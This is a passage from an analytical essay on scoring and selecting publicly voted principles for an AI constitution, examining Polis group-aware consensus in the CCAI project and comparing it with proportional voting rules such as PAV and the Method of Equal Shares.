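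That comparison depends on groups that stay the same while opinions change. If the lab had grouped people by their answers, many could have changed groups after the discussion, and it would have been hard to tell whether the groups had moved closer together or merely exchanged members. Fixed groups also make the result easier to check, because anyone can recalculate how people over 65 voted and compare their number in the sample with a census.

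Groups set in advance can also reveal objections that opinion groups hide. Suppose 1,000 people vote, 100 of them are disabled, and Polis sorts everyone into two groups of 500 with 50 disabled people in each. If all the disabled participants reject a statement and everyone else accepts it, agreement is 90% in both opinion groups. The statement appears to have broad support, even though the people it may affect most all reject it. CCAI's constitution includes a principle about accessibility for people with disabilities, but the group scores could not show whether disabled participants supported it.

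Conversely, grouping by age can miss a division in opinion. If half the people in every age band want the chatbot to put individual liberty first and half want it to put the common good first, all the age bands will look the same. Polis would have a good chance of finding the division, even if the convener didn't expect it and nobody revealed any personal details. The choice of which characteristics to group by also matters. CCAI, for example, could not have grouped its participants by race because it had no data on race.

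For a constitution, there is a good case for using both kinds of group. Groups found from votes are better at showing what people disagree about, while groups set in advance are better at showing whether a rule is unacceptable to people with a particular stake in it. Meta-statements make using both fairly easy in Polis, because participants answer them along with the other statements and the software leaves them out of the grouping. The convener can then check whether the opinion groups match what participants said about themselves. The convener should choose the fixed groups before seeing any votes. Otherwise they could try many characteristics and report only those that give a convenient result.

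### Before treating a group as a fact about the public

Gelauff advises conveners to analyse the votes again after the process ends, when they can clean the data and choose the grouping method deliberately. They should first remove invalid participants, rejected statements and meta-statements, then regroup everyone from scratch. The Polis database stores agree as −1 and disagree as +1, but the export reverses the signs. A convener can easily confuse the two formats and report the opposite of each group's views.

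A convener can next test whether there are any groups at all by shuffling each statement's votes separately among the people who voted on it. This keeps each statement's popularity and each person's missing votes, but removes any connection between a person's answers to different statements. If the shuffled votes produce silhouette coefficients about as high as the real votes do, there is little reason to believe the groups exist, and the convener should say so.

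Groups that pass this test may still depend on a few people or statements. The convener can check this by repeatedly leaving out a random tenth of the participants, regrouping the rest, and counting how many pairs of people stay together. The same check can be run by leaving out statements, and leaving out all the seed statements would show how far the convener's own questions created the division. If three groups fit almost as well as two, the convener should publish both versions, because the score that CCAI used multiplies one figure for each group, so the number of groups can change the result.

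Trying a different method is also worthwhile, because a division that several methods find is less likely to come from the assumptions of one of them. The Computational Democracy Project lists two among its own planned analyses: UMAP, which draws a map without requiring straight axes, and Leiden community detection, which links people who vote alike into a network and finds its tightly connected parts. Missing votes don't prevent such methods from finding patterns, as the project's *Sparse Matrix* points out, but a method can also find patterns that come from who saw which statements.

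Small conversations need particular caution. At the Civic AI Conference in Oxford in 2026, 61 people cast 551 votes on 20 statements, or about nine votes per person, and Polis reported three groups. If the groups were equal in size, each statement averaged about nine votes from each group, so one person changing their vote would move a group's agreement on that statement by about 11 percentage points. The three groups may well reflect real differences among the people there, but there are too few votes to describe those differences reliably.

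Even a stable group's share of the participants depends on how the convener recruited them, so it may not match the group's share of the public. CCAI's Group B was 35% of the people in the raw data, but everyone in the data had passed a screen for familiarity with generative AI, so we can't conclude that 35% of Americans think as its members do. The name a convener gives a group also matters, because "conservatives" is a guess unless somebody asked the members, whereas "people who put individual liberty first" describes how they voted.

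## Scoring the support for each statement

After sorting the participants into groups, a convener can score each statement and rank the statements by score. CCAI's conveners used group-aware consensus (GAC), Polis's built-in score. Small and colleagues designed it to help protect people from the "tyranny of the majority", in which the largest group always overrules the others.

### How group-aware consensus works

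Polis calculates the score in two steps:

1. For each group, estimate the probability that a member agrees with the statement, as (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2).
2. Multiply the estimates for all the groups.

An average CCAI statement had at most about 139 voters, roughly 90 from Group A and 49 from Group B. If 81 of the 90 and 38 of the 49 agree, the estimated agreement rates are 82/92, or 0.89, for Group A and 39/51, or 0.76, for Group B. GAC is the product of the two, 0.68.

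Because of the multiplication, a united group can almost veto a statement. If all 90 people in Group A agree and all 49 in Group B disagree, 65% of the voters agree, but GAC is only 0.02. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that this is deliberate, and that even one small group united against a statement can keep its score low.

In CCAI, scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. Different patterns of support can produce the same score. A score of 0.70 could result from 84% agreement in each group, or from 99% in one group and 71% in the other. A convener should therefore publish each group's agreement rate next to the score.

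As in comment routing, the added 1 and 2 start each estimate at 1/2, so a single agree vote doesn't count as 100% agreement. But 1/2 is a pessimistic starting point when the typical statement gets more than 80% agreement, as in CCAI. If 85% of voters in each of two groups agree, GAC is 0.71 with 100 voters per group but 0.67 with 20. With only four votes from each group, a statement scores 0.69 even if all eight people agree, so it could not have reached CCAI's cut-off of 0.723. This disadvantages statements that participants submit late, since they collect fewer votes.

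"All votes" includes passes, so a pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does. That makes sense if the convener wants only rules that people actively endorse. But people also pass because they find a statement confusing or don't know enough about the subject, so the score may be low for a technical rule that hardly anyone opposes. If each of two groups has 60 people who agree with such a rule, 5 who disagree and 35 who pass, GAC is 0.36. It would be 0.83 if the convener left out the passes.

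### Other scores for the same votes

Suppose Group A has 65% of the participants and Group B has 35%, about the same shares as in CCAI's chart. In Group A, 95% agree with Statement X and 85% agree with Statement Y. In Group B, 70% agree with Statement X and 86% agree with Statement Y. Suppose also that nobody passes and that there are enough votes that the added 1 and 2 make no difference.

The simplest score is overall agreement, the share of all voters who agree. A convener can also subtract the share who disagree, which treats a pass as better than a disagreement. A third score is the lowest agreement rate among the groups. Remesh, a platform that the United Nations has used for peacebuilding, scores statements this way, usually with groups the convener sets in advance.

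Community Notes takes a different approach. It is the system that the former Twitter uses to decide which user-written notes to show under posts. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, describe the model it fits to the votes:

predicted vote = μ + i_p + i_s + f_p × f_s

An agree vote is 1 and a disagree vote is −1. The term μ is people's general tendency to agree, and i_p is how readily person p agrees with anything. The main division of opinion forms a scale. The person's position on it is f_p, and the statement's slant towards one end is f_s. The score is based on i_s, the statement's appeal after the model has accounted for slant. If people at one end of the scale agree with a statement and people at the other end disagree, the slant explains their votes and i_s is close to zero.

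The calculation is easy if we put everyone in Group A at 1 and everyone in Group B at −1, and set μ and i_p to zero. The average votes on X, 0.90 in Group A and 0.40 in Group B, then give an i_s of 0.65 and a slant of 0.25. In practice, a computer estimates all the terms together and can place people anywhere on the scale, so nobody has to sort them into groups.

| Score | Statement X | Statement Y | Higher |
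|---|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement | 86.3% | 85.4% | X |
| Agreement minus disagreement | 72.5 points | 70.7 points | X |
| Group-aware consensus | 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665 | 0.85 × 0.86 = 0.731 | Y |
| Lowest group's agreement | 70% | 85% | Y |
| Community Notes (simplified) | 0.65 | 0.71 | Y |

With CCAI's cut-off, Y would enter the constitution and X would not, although X has more supporters. If 1,000 people voted, choosing Y over X would leave about nine more people with a rule they hadn't agreed to, but it would spread the dissent more evenly across the groups. About 105 of the 350 people in Group B did not agree with X, compared with 49 for Y.

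The case for Y is strongest if Group B is a lasting minority that would otherwise lose vote after vote. If the groups are only a loose statistical division among people who mostly agree, there is less reason to give a member of the smaller group more influence than a member of the larger one. The evidence that CCAI's groups were deeply divided is weak, so its conveners had less reason to protect the smaller group this way than mediators in a civil conflict would.

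Passes can also change the order. If half of the people who did not agree with Y had passed instead of disagreeing, Y would score higher on agreement minus disagreement, by 78.0 points to 72.5. Its GAC would stay the same.

### Group size and the number of groups

GAC does not weight groups by size. If Group B made up only 5% of participants, overall agreement would be 94% for X and 85% for Y, but GAC would still be 0.665 for X and 0.731 for Y, so Y would still score higher. Because such a small group can change which statement scores higher, it is important that the smallest group is real.

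*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) shows that GAC can be higher for a statement that most of the larger group did not agree with than for an equally popular one that a majority of each group supports. Suppose two groups have 70% and 30% of the voters, and 60% of all voters support a statement. If 60% of each group agrees, GAC is 0.36. If the same number of supporters includes everyone in the smaller group but only 43% of the larger one, GAC rises to 0.43. This happens because each extra supporter raises the agreement rate more in a small group than in a large one. For a fixed number of supporters, GAC is highest when each group contributes the same number of them, or as near to that as the group sizes allow. The lowest-group score is highest when each group has the same agreement rate, which is closer to what most people would mean by support across groups.

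Adding groups also lowers the score, because each one multiplies it by another number below 1. The table shows the score of a statement with 85% agreement in every group, and how much agreement a statement would need in every group to reach CCAI's cut-off.

| Number of groups | GAC with 85% agreement in every group | Agreement needed in every group for 0.723 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 85% |
| 3 | 0.61 | 90% |
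| 4 | 0.52 | 92% |
| 5 | 0.44 | 94% |

A fixed cut-off therefore becomes stricter as the number of groups grows, even if nobody's opinion changes. For the same reason, a convener can't compare scores from a conversation with two groups to scores from one with four.

A convener who takes the top 50 statements, whatever their scores, avoids this problem, but the ranking still depends on how the software divides participants into groups. Suppose it splits Group A into two halves with the same views on X and Y. X now scores 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.70, or 0.632, and Y scores 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.86, or 0.621. X has overtaken Y only because Group A's opinion counts twice. The lowest-group score would stay the same for both statements. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that GAC "can vary significantly" with the choice of groups, and Gelauff found that recomputing the groups often changes their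 number.

One remedy is to weight each group by its size. Blair and colleagues describe a family of averages with a setting, p, that controls how much the less supportive groups count. When p is 1, the result is overall agreement. As p falls, lower agreement rates count for more, until only the lowest matters. When p is 0, the convener raises each group's rate to the power of its share of the participants and multiplies the results. For X this is 0.95^0.65 × 0.70^0.35, or 0.8537, and for Y it is 0.8535. Splitting a group into halves with the same views doesn't change these figures. But X and Y are practically tied, so the convener still has to decide how much extra influence a small group should have.

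None of the cross-group scores does much to help a minority get its own proposals accepted. If everyone in Group B wants a rule and 40% of Group A agrees, the group-aware consensus score is 0.40 and the rule fails. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) warn in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* that selecting opinions by consensus can flatten conflicting preferences and erase minority voices. Group-aware consensus can protect a minority from rules it rejects, but a convener who also wants the constitution to include some rules supported mainly by a minority needs a different way to select the set.

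### Scoring without a single set of groups

Blair and colleagues argue that GAC's basic weakness is that it depends on a single division of the participants. They propose dividing participants by their responses to each statement instead. To score a statement about politeness, for example, they would first divide people by whether they agree that a chatbot should make jokes, and measure support for politeness on both sides. They would then repeat this for every other statement and average the results. One version, called pairwise disagreement, gives a statement a high score if it has many supporters and those supporters often disagree with one another about other things.

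They compared these scores with GAC on ballots from two French presidential elections, in which voters could approve of as many candidates as they liked. In the 2007 data, with 2,836 voters and 12 candidates, the centrist François Bayrou had 47% approval and came first on both new scores. GAC ranked him 11th and Arlette Laguiller, who had 43% approval, first. In the 2002 data, however, GAC had the same winner as one of the new scores. Even in 2007, the approval rates were far below those of a typical CCAI statement, so we can't infer that CCAI's ranking contains errors as large as the one for Bayrou.

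Blair and colleagues also deleted votes at random to see how well each score recovered its own ranking from the complete data. The new scores stayed reliable, but GAC became noticeably less so when fewer than half the votes remained. When the researchers imitated how Polis chooses statements for participants, GAC's ranking at low voting rates tended towards the reverse of its complete-data ranking. This seems alarming because CCAI had at most 14% of its possible votes.

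But the test gave GAC far fewer votes per person than CCAI did. Blair and colleagues excluded voters with fewer than seven votes before forming the groups, as Polis does. If they applied this minimum after deleting votes, then with 12 candidates and 15% of the votes remaining, only about two of the 2,836 voters would be expected to have enough votes. CCAI's participants cast about 38 votes each, so nearly all would have been included. The experiment is good evidence that GAC is unreliable when people cast very few votes, but it doesn't show how reliable the score is when they cast 38 votes on 275 statements. A convener can test this by deleting some of the votes in their own data and scoring the statements again.

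In a real Polis conversation about a $15 minimum wage in Seattle, with 339 voters and 54 statements, three scores produced three different winners. The GAC winner, with 59% approval, was a warning that customers would have to pay higher prices. The winner under the score based on the less supportive side of each division, with 63%, was a statement that businesses should not pay less than a livable wage. The pairwise disagreement winner, with 72%, was a statement that something had to be done about inequality and that this was "a good if imperfect start". The GAC winner describes a cost of the policy and the other two defend it, so the choice of score could affect what a reader sees as the common ground.

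### Combining two scores

A convener can use more than one score. Between April and July 2024, Konya and colleagues used two in a project they ran with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, which involved more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. The participants were Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. They wrote statements on Remesh and voted on some of each other's, and software predicted the missing votes.

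The team first selected statements whose agreement rate was above a threshold in every demographic group. The groups included divisions by age, gender and religiosity as well as the three sides. With so many groups, one mistaken prediction about a small group could exclude a statement that Israelis and Palestinians both supported. The team therefore also used the Community Notes model to select statements with high appeal and little slant. They kept every statement from either selection.

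Combining the lists this way reduces the chance of losing a good statement but raises the chance of including a bad one, so Konya and colleagues added a final vote. A language model first condensed the selected statements, and people from all sides reviewed the results. The participants then voted on every final statement, with no predicted votes. About 120 people took part in this joint phase. Five demands to world leaders each won at least 90% agreement on every side, and five messages to people in the region each won at least 84%.

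These are impressive figures for such a conflict, though the participants were peacebuilders, who are more likely than other people to find common ground. We also can't tell from the figures whether two scores worked better than one, because Konya and colleagues do not report how many statements each score added, and the final vote was on rewritten statements. Using two scores is still a sensible precaution for a convener whose score may be unreliable, provided that participants get to vote on the result.

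The final vote also measured how much each demand mattered to participants relative to the others, which agreement scores can't do. Participants ranked the five demands by preference, with one point for a first place, half a point for a second, a third of a point for a third, and so on. The demand for an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages mattered far more to them than the rest. It averaged 0.88 points, and no other demand averaged more than 0.33. Yet all five demands had lowest-group agreement between 90% and 94%, and the ceasefire demand came only fourth, with 92%.

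CCAI's participants did not rank the statements. Their constitution includes one principle favoring the "most friendly" response and another against torture, slavery and cruelty. High scores for both would show that people accept them, but not which they consider more important.

### Do these scores reward vague wording?

Konya and colleagues point out that people on different sides usually agree more easily on abstract or bland statements than on specific ones. A score based only on agreement may therefore favour rules that nobody objects to because they commit nobody to anything. This would be a serious problem for a constitution, since a model has to apply its principles to particular requests.

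*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) tests part of this concern, which its co-author Konya had helped raise. It defines a rule as ambiguous if people disagree about what it permits. Suppose 30 raters are asked whether the rule "students cannot use AI for their homework" permits a student to use AI to quiz herself on the course material. If they all give the same answer, the disagreement is 0. If 27 give one answer and 3 the other, it is 4 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.36. If they split evenly, it is 1. A rule's ambiguity is its average disagreement over many cases.

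Dong and colleagues used language models to invent the cases and rate them, because getting enough human judgements would have been expensive. They measured ambiguity in four Polis conversations, one about Uber in Taiwan and three from Austria's citizens' assembly on climate policy, about energy, housing, and production and consumption. They then compared each statement's ambiguity with its agreement rate in the less supportive of the two opinion groups. They included only statements to which at least 20% of each group had responded, which left between 63 and 133 per conversation.

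Dong and colleagues found no significant link between ambiguity and cross-group support in any of the four conversations. When they repeated the analysis with other minimum response rates, no conversation showed a stable tendency for vaguer statements to do better. In the energy conversation, vaguer statements tended to rank lower, with correlations between −0.14 and −0.30 for minimum response rates from 10% to 40%. The researchers treat this pattern as only suggestive because it appeared in just one of the four conversations.

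The result makes a strong general reward for ambiguity less likely, but the analysis could have missed a moderate one. In a test on 20 rules about speech at American universities, the simulated raters' scores correlated at only 0.48 with human raters' scores. If the simulated raters were about that accurate for Polis statements, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as roughly 0.2, too small to be significant with 63 statements. Dong and colleagues also used machine translations of the Chinese and German statements, and did not account for other differences between statements, such as length.

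Unlike Polis, they also left passes out of the agreement rates. GAC counts a pass as not agreeing, so if people tend to pass on vague statements, GAC would score those statements lower than this study did. That would offer some protection against vagueness.

A second dataset shows how vagueness might weaken support without changing the votes in Polis. It comes from an AI system that drafts statements for small groups of British participants, who rated their agreement with the drafts on a seven-point scale. As the drafts became more ambiguous, fewer people strongly agreed and more people slightly agreed or were neutral, while the share who disagreed changed little. Polis would record strong and slight agreement as the same vote, so a convener who wants to distinguish them needs a scale with more than one level of agreement.

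The study also does not show whether these scores favour bland statements, because a rule can be bland without being ambiguous. Most people could tell whether a response obeys "The AI should never sexually harass users", and hardly anyone would oppose the rule. Including it is reasonable, but the developer learns little from it about where people's views differ. Nobody has published a test of CCAI's own statements for ambiguity or blandness.

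### What CCAI's low polarisation means

Huang and colleagues concluded from the votes that participants "tended to agree on how AI chatbot systems should behave". Their evidence included a polarisation index, which compares the shares of participants who agree and disagree with a statement. The median was only 0.25.

The index can be misleading when many people pass. If 10% agree, 10% disagree and 80% pass, the index is 1, the highest possible value, although most people took no side. Huang and colleagues therefore also calculated an adjusted index, which is the original multiplied by the share of votes that were not passes. Here it is 0.2. CCAI's adjusted median was 0.23, so passes made little difference overall.

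A low index means that one answer clearly won, but that answer may be "disagree". The index also does not measure disagreement between groups. Statement X, which 95% of one group and 70% of the other support, has an index of 0.275. Statement Y, which 85% and 86% support, has an index of 0.293, so it counts as slightly more polarised even though the two groups hardly differ on it. The index is a useful summary of how one-sided the votes were, but a convener needs the separate group rates to see who disagrees with whom.

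CCAI's median is good evidence that most statements had a clear majority on one side. It is weaker evidence that people agree about how chatbots should behave, because the statements were mostly general. Two people can want a chatbot to be unbiased and still disagree about whether a particular answer on immigration is biased. Dong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Eleanor Clifford and others in which different executors applying the same constitution to cases agreed only 73% of the time.

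Participants also voted on each statement separately, so they never had to choose between two rules they liked. Someone could agree that a chatbot should be honest and that it should be kind without deciding what it should tell someone who has written a bad novel. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address such conflicts and left the trade-offs to the model.

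## Setting the cut-off and selecting the set of principles

Ranking the statements by score does not determine how many to accept. CCAI's conveners had ranked 275 statements and needed a list that Anthropic's existing training method could use.

### How CCAI set its cut-off

Huang and colleagues matched the length of the list to Anthropic's own constitution, in which they counted 95 distinct ideas across 58 principles. Two people independently split the public statements into distinct ideas and settled their differences by consensus. The team then accepted statements from the highest GAC down until they had 95 ideas. The cut-off fell at a score of 0.723, which corresponds to about 85% agreement in each group and is just above the median of 0.70.

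The team gave two reasons for copying the length. They had not changed their training algorithms, and thought these were more likely to work on a constitution about as long and as dense with ideas as their existing one. They also wanted to compare the two constitutions and the models trained on them, which is easier if both constitutions cover about the same amount. They acknowledged that no "true" reference point existed. These are good reasons for an experiment, but they have nothing to do with what the participants wanted. If Anthropic's employees had written a constitution with 60 ideas, the public one would have had 60 too.

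Both lists contained 95 ideas, but Anthropic's constitution had 58 principles and the public one had 75. Huang and colleagues mention matching the number of principles as an alternative, which would have removed about 17 principles from the public list. The count of ideas also depends on how finely people split them. A statement that the AI should be "kind, honest, and helpful" could contain one idea or three, and a team that counts three will reach its target number of ideas sooner.

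They also suggest having no cut-off, keeping every statement and using the higher-scoring ones more often in training. If the weights were proportional to GAC, the statements that CCAI left out would together have received between a quarter and half of the total weight, because the average score was 0.64 and the highest was 0.96. A convener who wants unpopular statements to have little effect would need weights that fall much faster than the scores.

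Chance also affected which statements passed. If 90 people in Group A and 49 in Group B voted on a statement that 85% of each group really agreed with, sampling error would typically move the measured score by about 0.05 in either direction, more than twice the distance between the median and the cut-off. Two people in Group B switching from "disagree" to "agree" would raise the score by about 0.03. A convener can allow for this by treating statements within 0.05 of the cut-off as undecided and asking more people to vote on them.

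### Statements that missed

Some of the example statements that Huang and colleagues published failed because few people agreed with them. These include "AI should not give advice", "AI should have emotion" and a statement against training AI on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. The two seed statements about the common good and individual liberty failed because the opinion groups differed over them.

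These would have failed under almost any cut-off. The statements that just missed are more informative, but the paper doesn't list them. The seed statements give some idea of what else fell below the line. Twelve of the 21 did not reach the constitution, so they presumably scored below 0.723. They include statements that the AI should support democracy, respect non-Western perspectives, protect free speech, and not act as if it were giving official professional advice. The public constitution does include principles favouring the response that is "more convenient", "most worthwhile" and "most acceptable".

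A statement can miss the cut-off even if most participants agreed with it. If 84% of each group agrees, for example, the score is 0.706 and the statement fails. The absence of the seed statement about supporting democracy from the public constitution therefore does not show that the public did not ask for an AI that supports democracy, because most participants may well have agreed with that statement. The published votes would show how close each excluded statement came to the cut-off.

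### Ranking statements one by one or choosing a set

A ranking scores each statement separately, so it can fill a list with near-copies, since people who like a statement will usually like a rewording of it too. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) describes this problem in constitutions that researchers derive from people's comparisons of responses. Selecting the principles that did best individually produced several very similar ones, whereas principles selected for how well the whole list performed corrected one another's errors.

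CCAI largely avoided repetition because the team counted distinct ideas, so another statement about objectivity took up no extra room unless it added something new. But people may judge a complete list differently from its individual principles. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), participants compared constitutions produced by two methods. They showed little preference between the methods when they saw principles one at a time, but preferred one method's constitutions on every measure when they saw each as a whole. Factuality mattered most to their choice between whole constitutions, although they had rated it about the same as other principles.

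A list without repetition can still be unfair. The same 60% of voters may support all ten statements on it, while the other 40% get nothing they asked for. To detect this, a convener has to look at who supports each statement as well as how many people do. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* points out that selecting statements from agree votes is mathematically the same as electing a committee when voters can approve as many candidates as they like. Social choice theorists call this multi-winner voting and have studied it for more than a century. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, propose using results from this field at many stages of AI development.

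### An example with 27 statements and ten places

Kraiczy, Papasotiropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Proportional Committee Elections with Positive and Negative Votes*, cite CCAI as one of the places where people already vote for and against proposals. They also give an example in which the main methods give different results. In it, 100 voters, split into groups of 60 and 40, choose ten of 27 candidates, treated here as statements.

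| Statements | The 60 voters | The 40 voters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minority statements | neutral | agree |
| 7 contested statements | agree | disagree |
| 10 majority statements | agree | neutral |

The simplest method picks the statements with the most agree votes. The contested and majority statements have 60 agree votes each and the minority statements have 40, so all ten places go to statements that the larger group supports. If the convener breaks ties in the order of the table, the list contains all seven contested statements and three majority ones. It then includes every statement that the other 40 voters oppose and none that they agree with.

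Net approval subtracts disagree votes from agree votes. The majority statements still score 60, but the minority statements score 40 and the contested ones 20, so all ten places go to the majority statements. The set no longer includes the statements the 40 voters oppose, but it still includes none of the minority statements.

GAC is meant to protect smaller groups, but it does not help here, because a neutral vote does not count as agreement and every one of the 27 statements has a group in which nobody agrees. Without the small numbers that Polis adds to each estimate, every statement would score zero and GAC could not rank them. With those numbers, and with neutral voters recorded as passing, the contested and majority statements score 61/62 × 1/42, or 0.023, and the minority statements score 1/62 × 41/42, or 0.016. GAC ranks a statement that 40 people oppose level with one that nobody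 opposes, and ranks both above the minority statements. None of the statements would meet CCAI's cut-off, so the constitution would be empty.

Most people would probably think it better to choose six majority statements and four minority ones. Each group then gets places in proportion to its size, and nobody has to accept a rule they oppose.

### Proportional rules

Proportional rules are designed to find answers like this. Most of them start from a property called justified representation. With 100 voters and ten places, each place corresponds to ten voters, so justified representation requires that whenever ten or more voters all agree with some statement, at least one of those voters agrees with something on the final list. With n voters and k places, the minimum group size is n/k.

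The lists chosen by most approvals and by net approval both fail this test, because neither includes any of the ten statements that the 40 voters share. Replacing one majority statement with a minority statement would make either list pass. But 40% of the voters would still get only 10% of the places, so researchers have proposed a stronger version called extended justified representation. It requires that if a group is large enough for ℓ places and its members all agree with the same ℓ or more statements, at least one member agrees with at least ℓ of the statements chosen. In the example, ℓ is four for the smaller group and six for the larger one.

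Proportional Approval Voting (PAV) meets the stronger requirement by giving less weight to each additional statement that a voter agrees with. A list earns 1 point from a voter for the first statement they agree with, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. PAV selects the list with the most points. Ten statements that only the 60 voters support earn 60 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10), or 175.7 points. Six statements for the 60 and four for the other 40 earn 230.3, the most of any division. A seventh statement for the 60 would add 60/7, or 8.6 points, but would replace the fourth statement for the 40, which is worth 40/4, or 10 points.

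The Method of Equal Shares gets there by giving the voters imaginary money:

1. Divide the number of places equally among the voters. Here each voter receives 10/100, or 0.10.
2. Set the price of every statement at 1. Its supporters share the cost as equally as their remaining money allows.
3. Find the statement for which the highest payment by any one supporter is lowest. Add it to the list and collect the money.
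4. Repeat until no statement's supporters can afford it.

A statement with 60 supporters costs each of them 0.017, and one with 40 supporters costs each of them 0.025. The procedure selects the larger group's statements first because they cost each supporter less, but after six of them the 60 voters have spent all their money. The 40 voters still have all of theirs, which buys exactly four statements.

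One advantage of these rules over GAC is that they do not need opinion groups. Their protection applies to every set of voters who agree on something, whether or not the software found that set, so changing the number of opinion groups cannot change the result.

A convener can use GAC and still require justified representation. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) chooses the list with the highest total score among those that satisfy justified representation. It shows why the requirement is needed with an example of six users and three places, in which picking the comments with the best support across two groups leaves four users without any comment they approve of. It also proves that when opinions fall into a few clusters, the requirement usually lowers the total score little or not at all. In tests on comments about campus protests,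 the requirement made the selected comments more representative without making them noticeably worse on other measures.

However, the basic requirement is weak. Hafid and colleagues point out that two very popular opinions may satisfy it for everyone, which leaves the rest of the list unconstrained. They tested a stricter version in which every selected opinion has to represent about the same number of people, and added a condition against redundant opinions. No method did best on every criterion, but this combination gave the best compromise between representation and diversity for lists of about one to five opinions, which are far shorter than a constitution with 75 principles.

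### When people vote against statements

Both proportional rules, as described so far, ignore disagreement. The six places they give the larger group could all go to contested statements. Kraiczy and colleagues propose two ways to account for votes against a statement, which can lead to very different constitutions.

One option is to tax opposition. The price of a statement becomes its number of supporters divided by its supporters minus its opponents. A majority statement still costs 1, but a contested one costs 60/(60 − 40), or 3. The 60 voters therefore spend their money on majority statements, and the Method of Equal Shares selects six of those and four minority statements. The tax also guarantees a limit on what a group can impose on its opponents. Here, at most two contested statements could be selected, because the 60 supporters outnumber the 40 opponents by only 20, enough for two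 places.

Under the other approach, keeping out a statement you oppose counts as much as getting in one you support. Kraiczy and colleagues consider this more natural for selecting statements, where the aim is to combine opinions fairly. They prefer the tax when the people or projects chosen are themselves supposed to represent voters.

In the 27-statement example, their preferred approach for statements selects nothing the smaller group agrees with. If no contested statement gets in, PAV counts seven successes for each of the 40 voters, one for each statement kept out. A minority statement would be their eighth success, worth 40/8, or 5 points. It would replace the larger group's tenth statement, which is worth 60/10, or 6 points. PAV therefore selects all ten majority statements, as net approval did.

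| Method | Minority | Contested | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most agree votes | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Net approval | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| GAC, with neutral voters recorded as passing | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| PAV, ignoring disagreement | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| PAV, counting statements kept out | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Equal Shares with the opposition tax | 4 | 0 | 6 |

(Wherever contested and majority statements tie, the table takes the contested ones first.)

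Counting the seven exclusions as wins for the smaller group may be unfair. The larger group lost nothing when the contested statements were left out, since it had ten others that it liked equally well. Voters can also use up influence by opposing statements that never had a chance. Suppose five people are choosing one statement. Three of them support B and oppose A, the other two support C, and nobody supports A. B should win by three to two. But PAV counts the exclusion of A as a first success for B's three supporters. B would be their second, so it scores only 3 × 1/2, or 1.5 points, while C scores 2 and is selected.

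Kraiczy and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe ways of ignoring irrelevant opposition, but neither PAV nor the other rule they examined for this approach can always avoid the problem completely. It would matter in practice in an exercise like CCAI, where participants voted on statements such as "AI should be an ordained minister" and should not lose influence over the constitution by disagreeing with them.

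### Proportional choice when most votes are missing

The 27-statement example assumes that everyone voted on every statement. In CCAI, at least 86% of the possible votes were missing. Missing votes hurt proportional rules more than simple rankings, because estimating a statement's popularity only requires enough people who saw it, while finding out whether two statements have the same supporters requires people who saw both.

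The proof in *Representation with Incomplete Votes* builds on this difference. Suppose half the voters agree only with statement 1, the other half agree only with statements 2 and 3, and the list has two places. All three statements have 50% support, so the percentages can't show that a fair list must include statement 1. Only votes from people who voted on more than one of the statements can show which ones have the same supporters. If CCAI had shown each of its participants 38 of the 275 statements at random, about 19 people would have seen any given pair, and only two or three would have seen any given set of three.

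With longer lists, the convener may need to know about larger combinations of statements. For some list lengths, any method that decides in advance which statements to show people provably needs a number of voters that grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements. Doubling the statements would multiply the voters needed by about 2,000. This is a worst case, and real opinions may be much easier to learn, but it rules out any general guarantee for a convener who chooses which statements to show without looking at earlier votes.

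Choosing which statements to show people as the votes come in reduces the number of voters needed. The method starts with any list of the right length and shows new participants that list along with some other statements. It then finds the outside statement that would add most to the proportional approval voting (PAV) score and uses it to replace the listed statement whose removal would lower the score least. It repeats this until no addition would raise the score much. The number of voters needed grows only slightly faster than the number of statements, but it also grows with the length of the list, by up to the sixth power for the full guarantee and up to the third for an approximate one.

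The guarantee also holds only if each participant votes on more statements than the list has places. CCAI's participants cast about 38 votes each, so the guarantee could not have applied to the constitution's 75 principles, and it is better suited to a list of ten.

In practice, the method did better than the worst case suggests. The authors tested a refined version on 13 Polis datasets, choosing five, seven or ten statements, with 20 votes from each person. It met a strict test of proportionality in 83% of cases. Picking the statements with the most approvals fell short in 38% of cases, even though that method had access to everyone's votes on everything, including the estimated ones. (Failing the test doesn't prove that a list is unrepresentative, because the test is stricter than the property it checks.)

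In a test on Reddit votes, the researchers combined one forum on the American left with one on the right and selected ten comments. When they picked the comments with the most approvals, about 25% of voters approved of at most one of the ten. PAV reduced that share to less than 10%, but also lowered the share of voters who approved of at least seven from about 60% to about 40%.

These results don't show that CCAI's list was unrepresentative. Before the Polis tests, the researchers removed every statement with more than 60% approval, because such statements made proportionality trivial. The same filter would have removed CCAI's entire constitution. With two groups, a GAC of 0.723 is possible only if at least 72% of each group agrees, so the average member of either group probably agrees with most of the list. A group with 35% of the participants is entitled to about 35% of the places on the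 list, and by this measure it has far more.

But the measure gives every agree vote full weight, however little the voter cares about the rule. A group could agree with 90% of the constitution and still not get the few rules it cares about most. Conveners who want a proportional rule to make a difference should apply it, as the researchers did, only to the statements without near-unanimous support.

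### Thresholds and the right to block

A convener could also choose not to fix the number of principles in advance. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies "collective consent", in which a society decides which options are acceptable and may accept all of them or none. Each decision has to be defensible on its own, which is a reasonable requirement for a rule that will guide an AI model.

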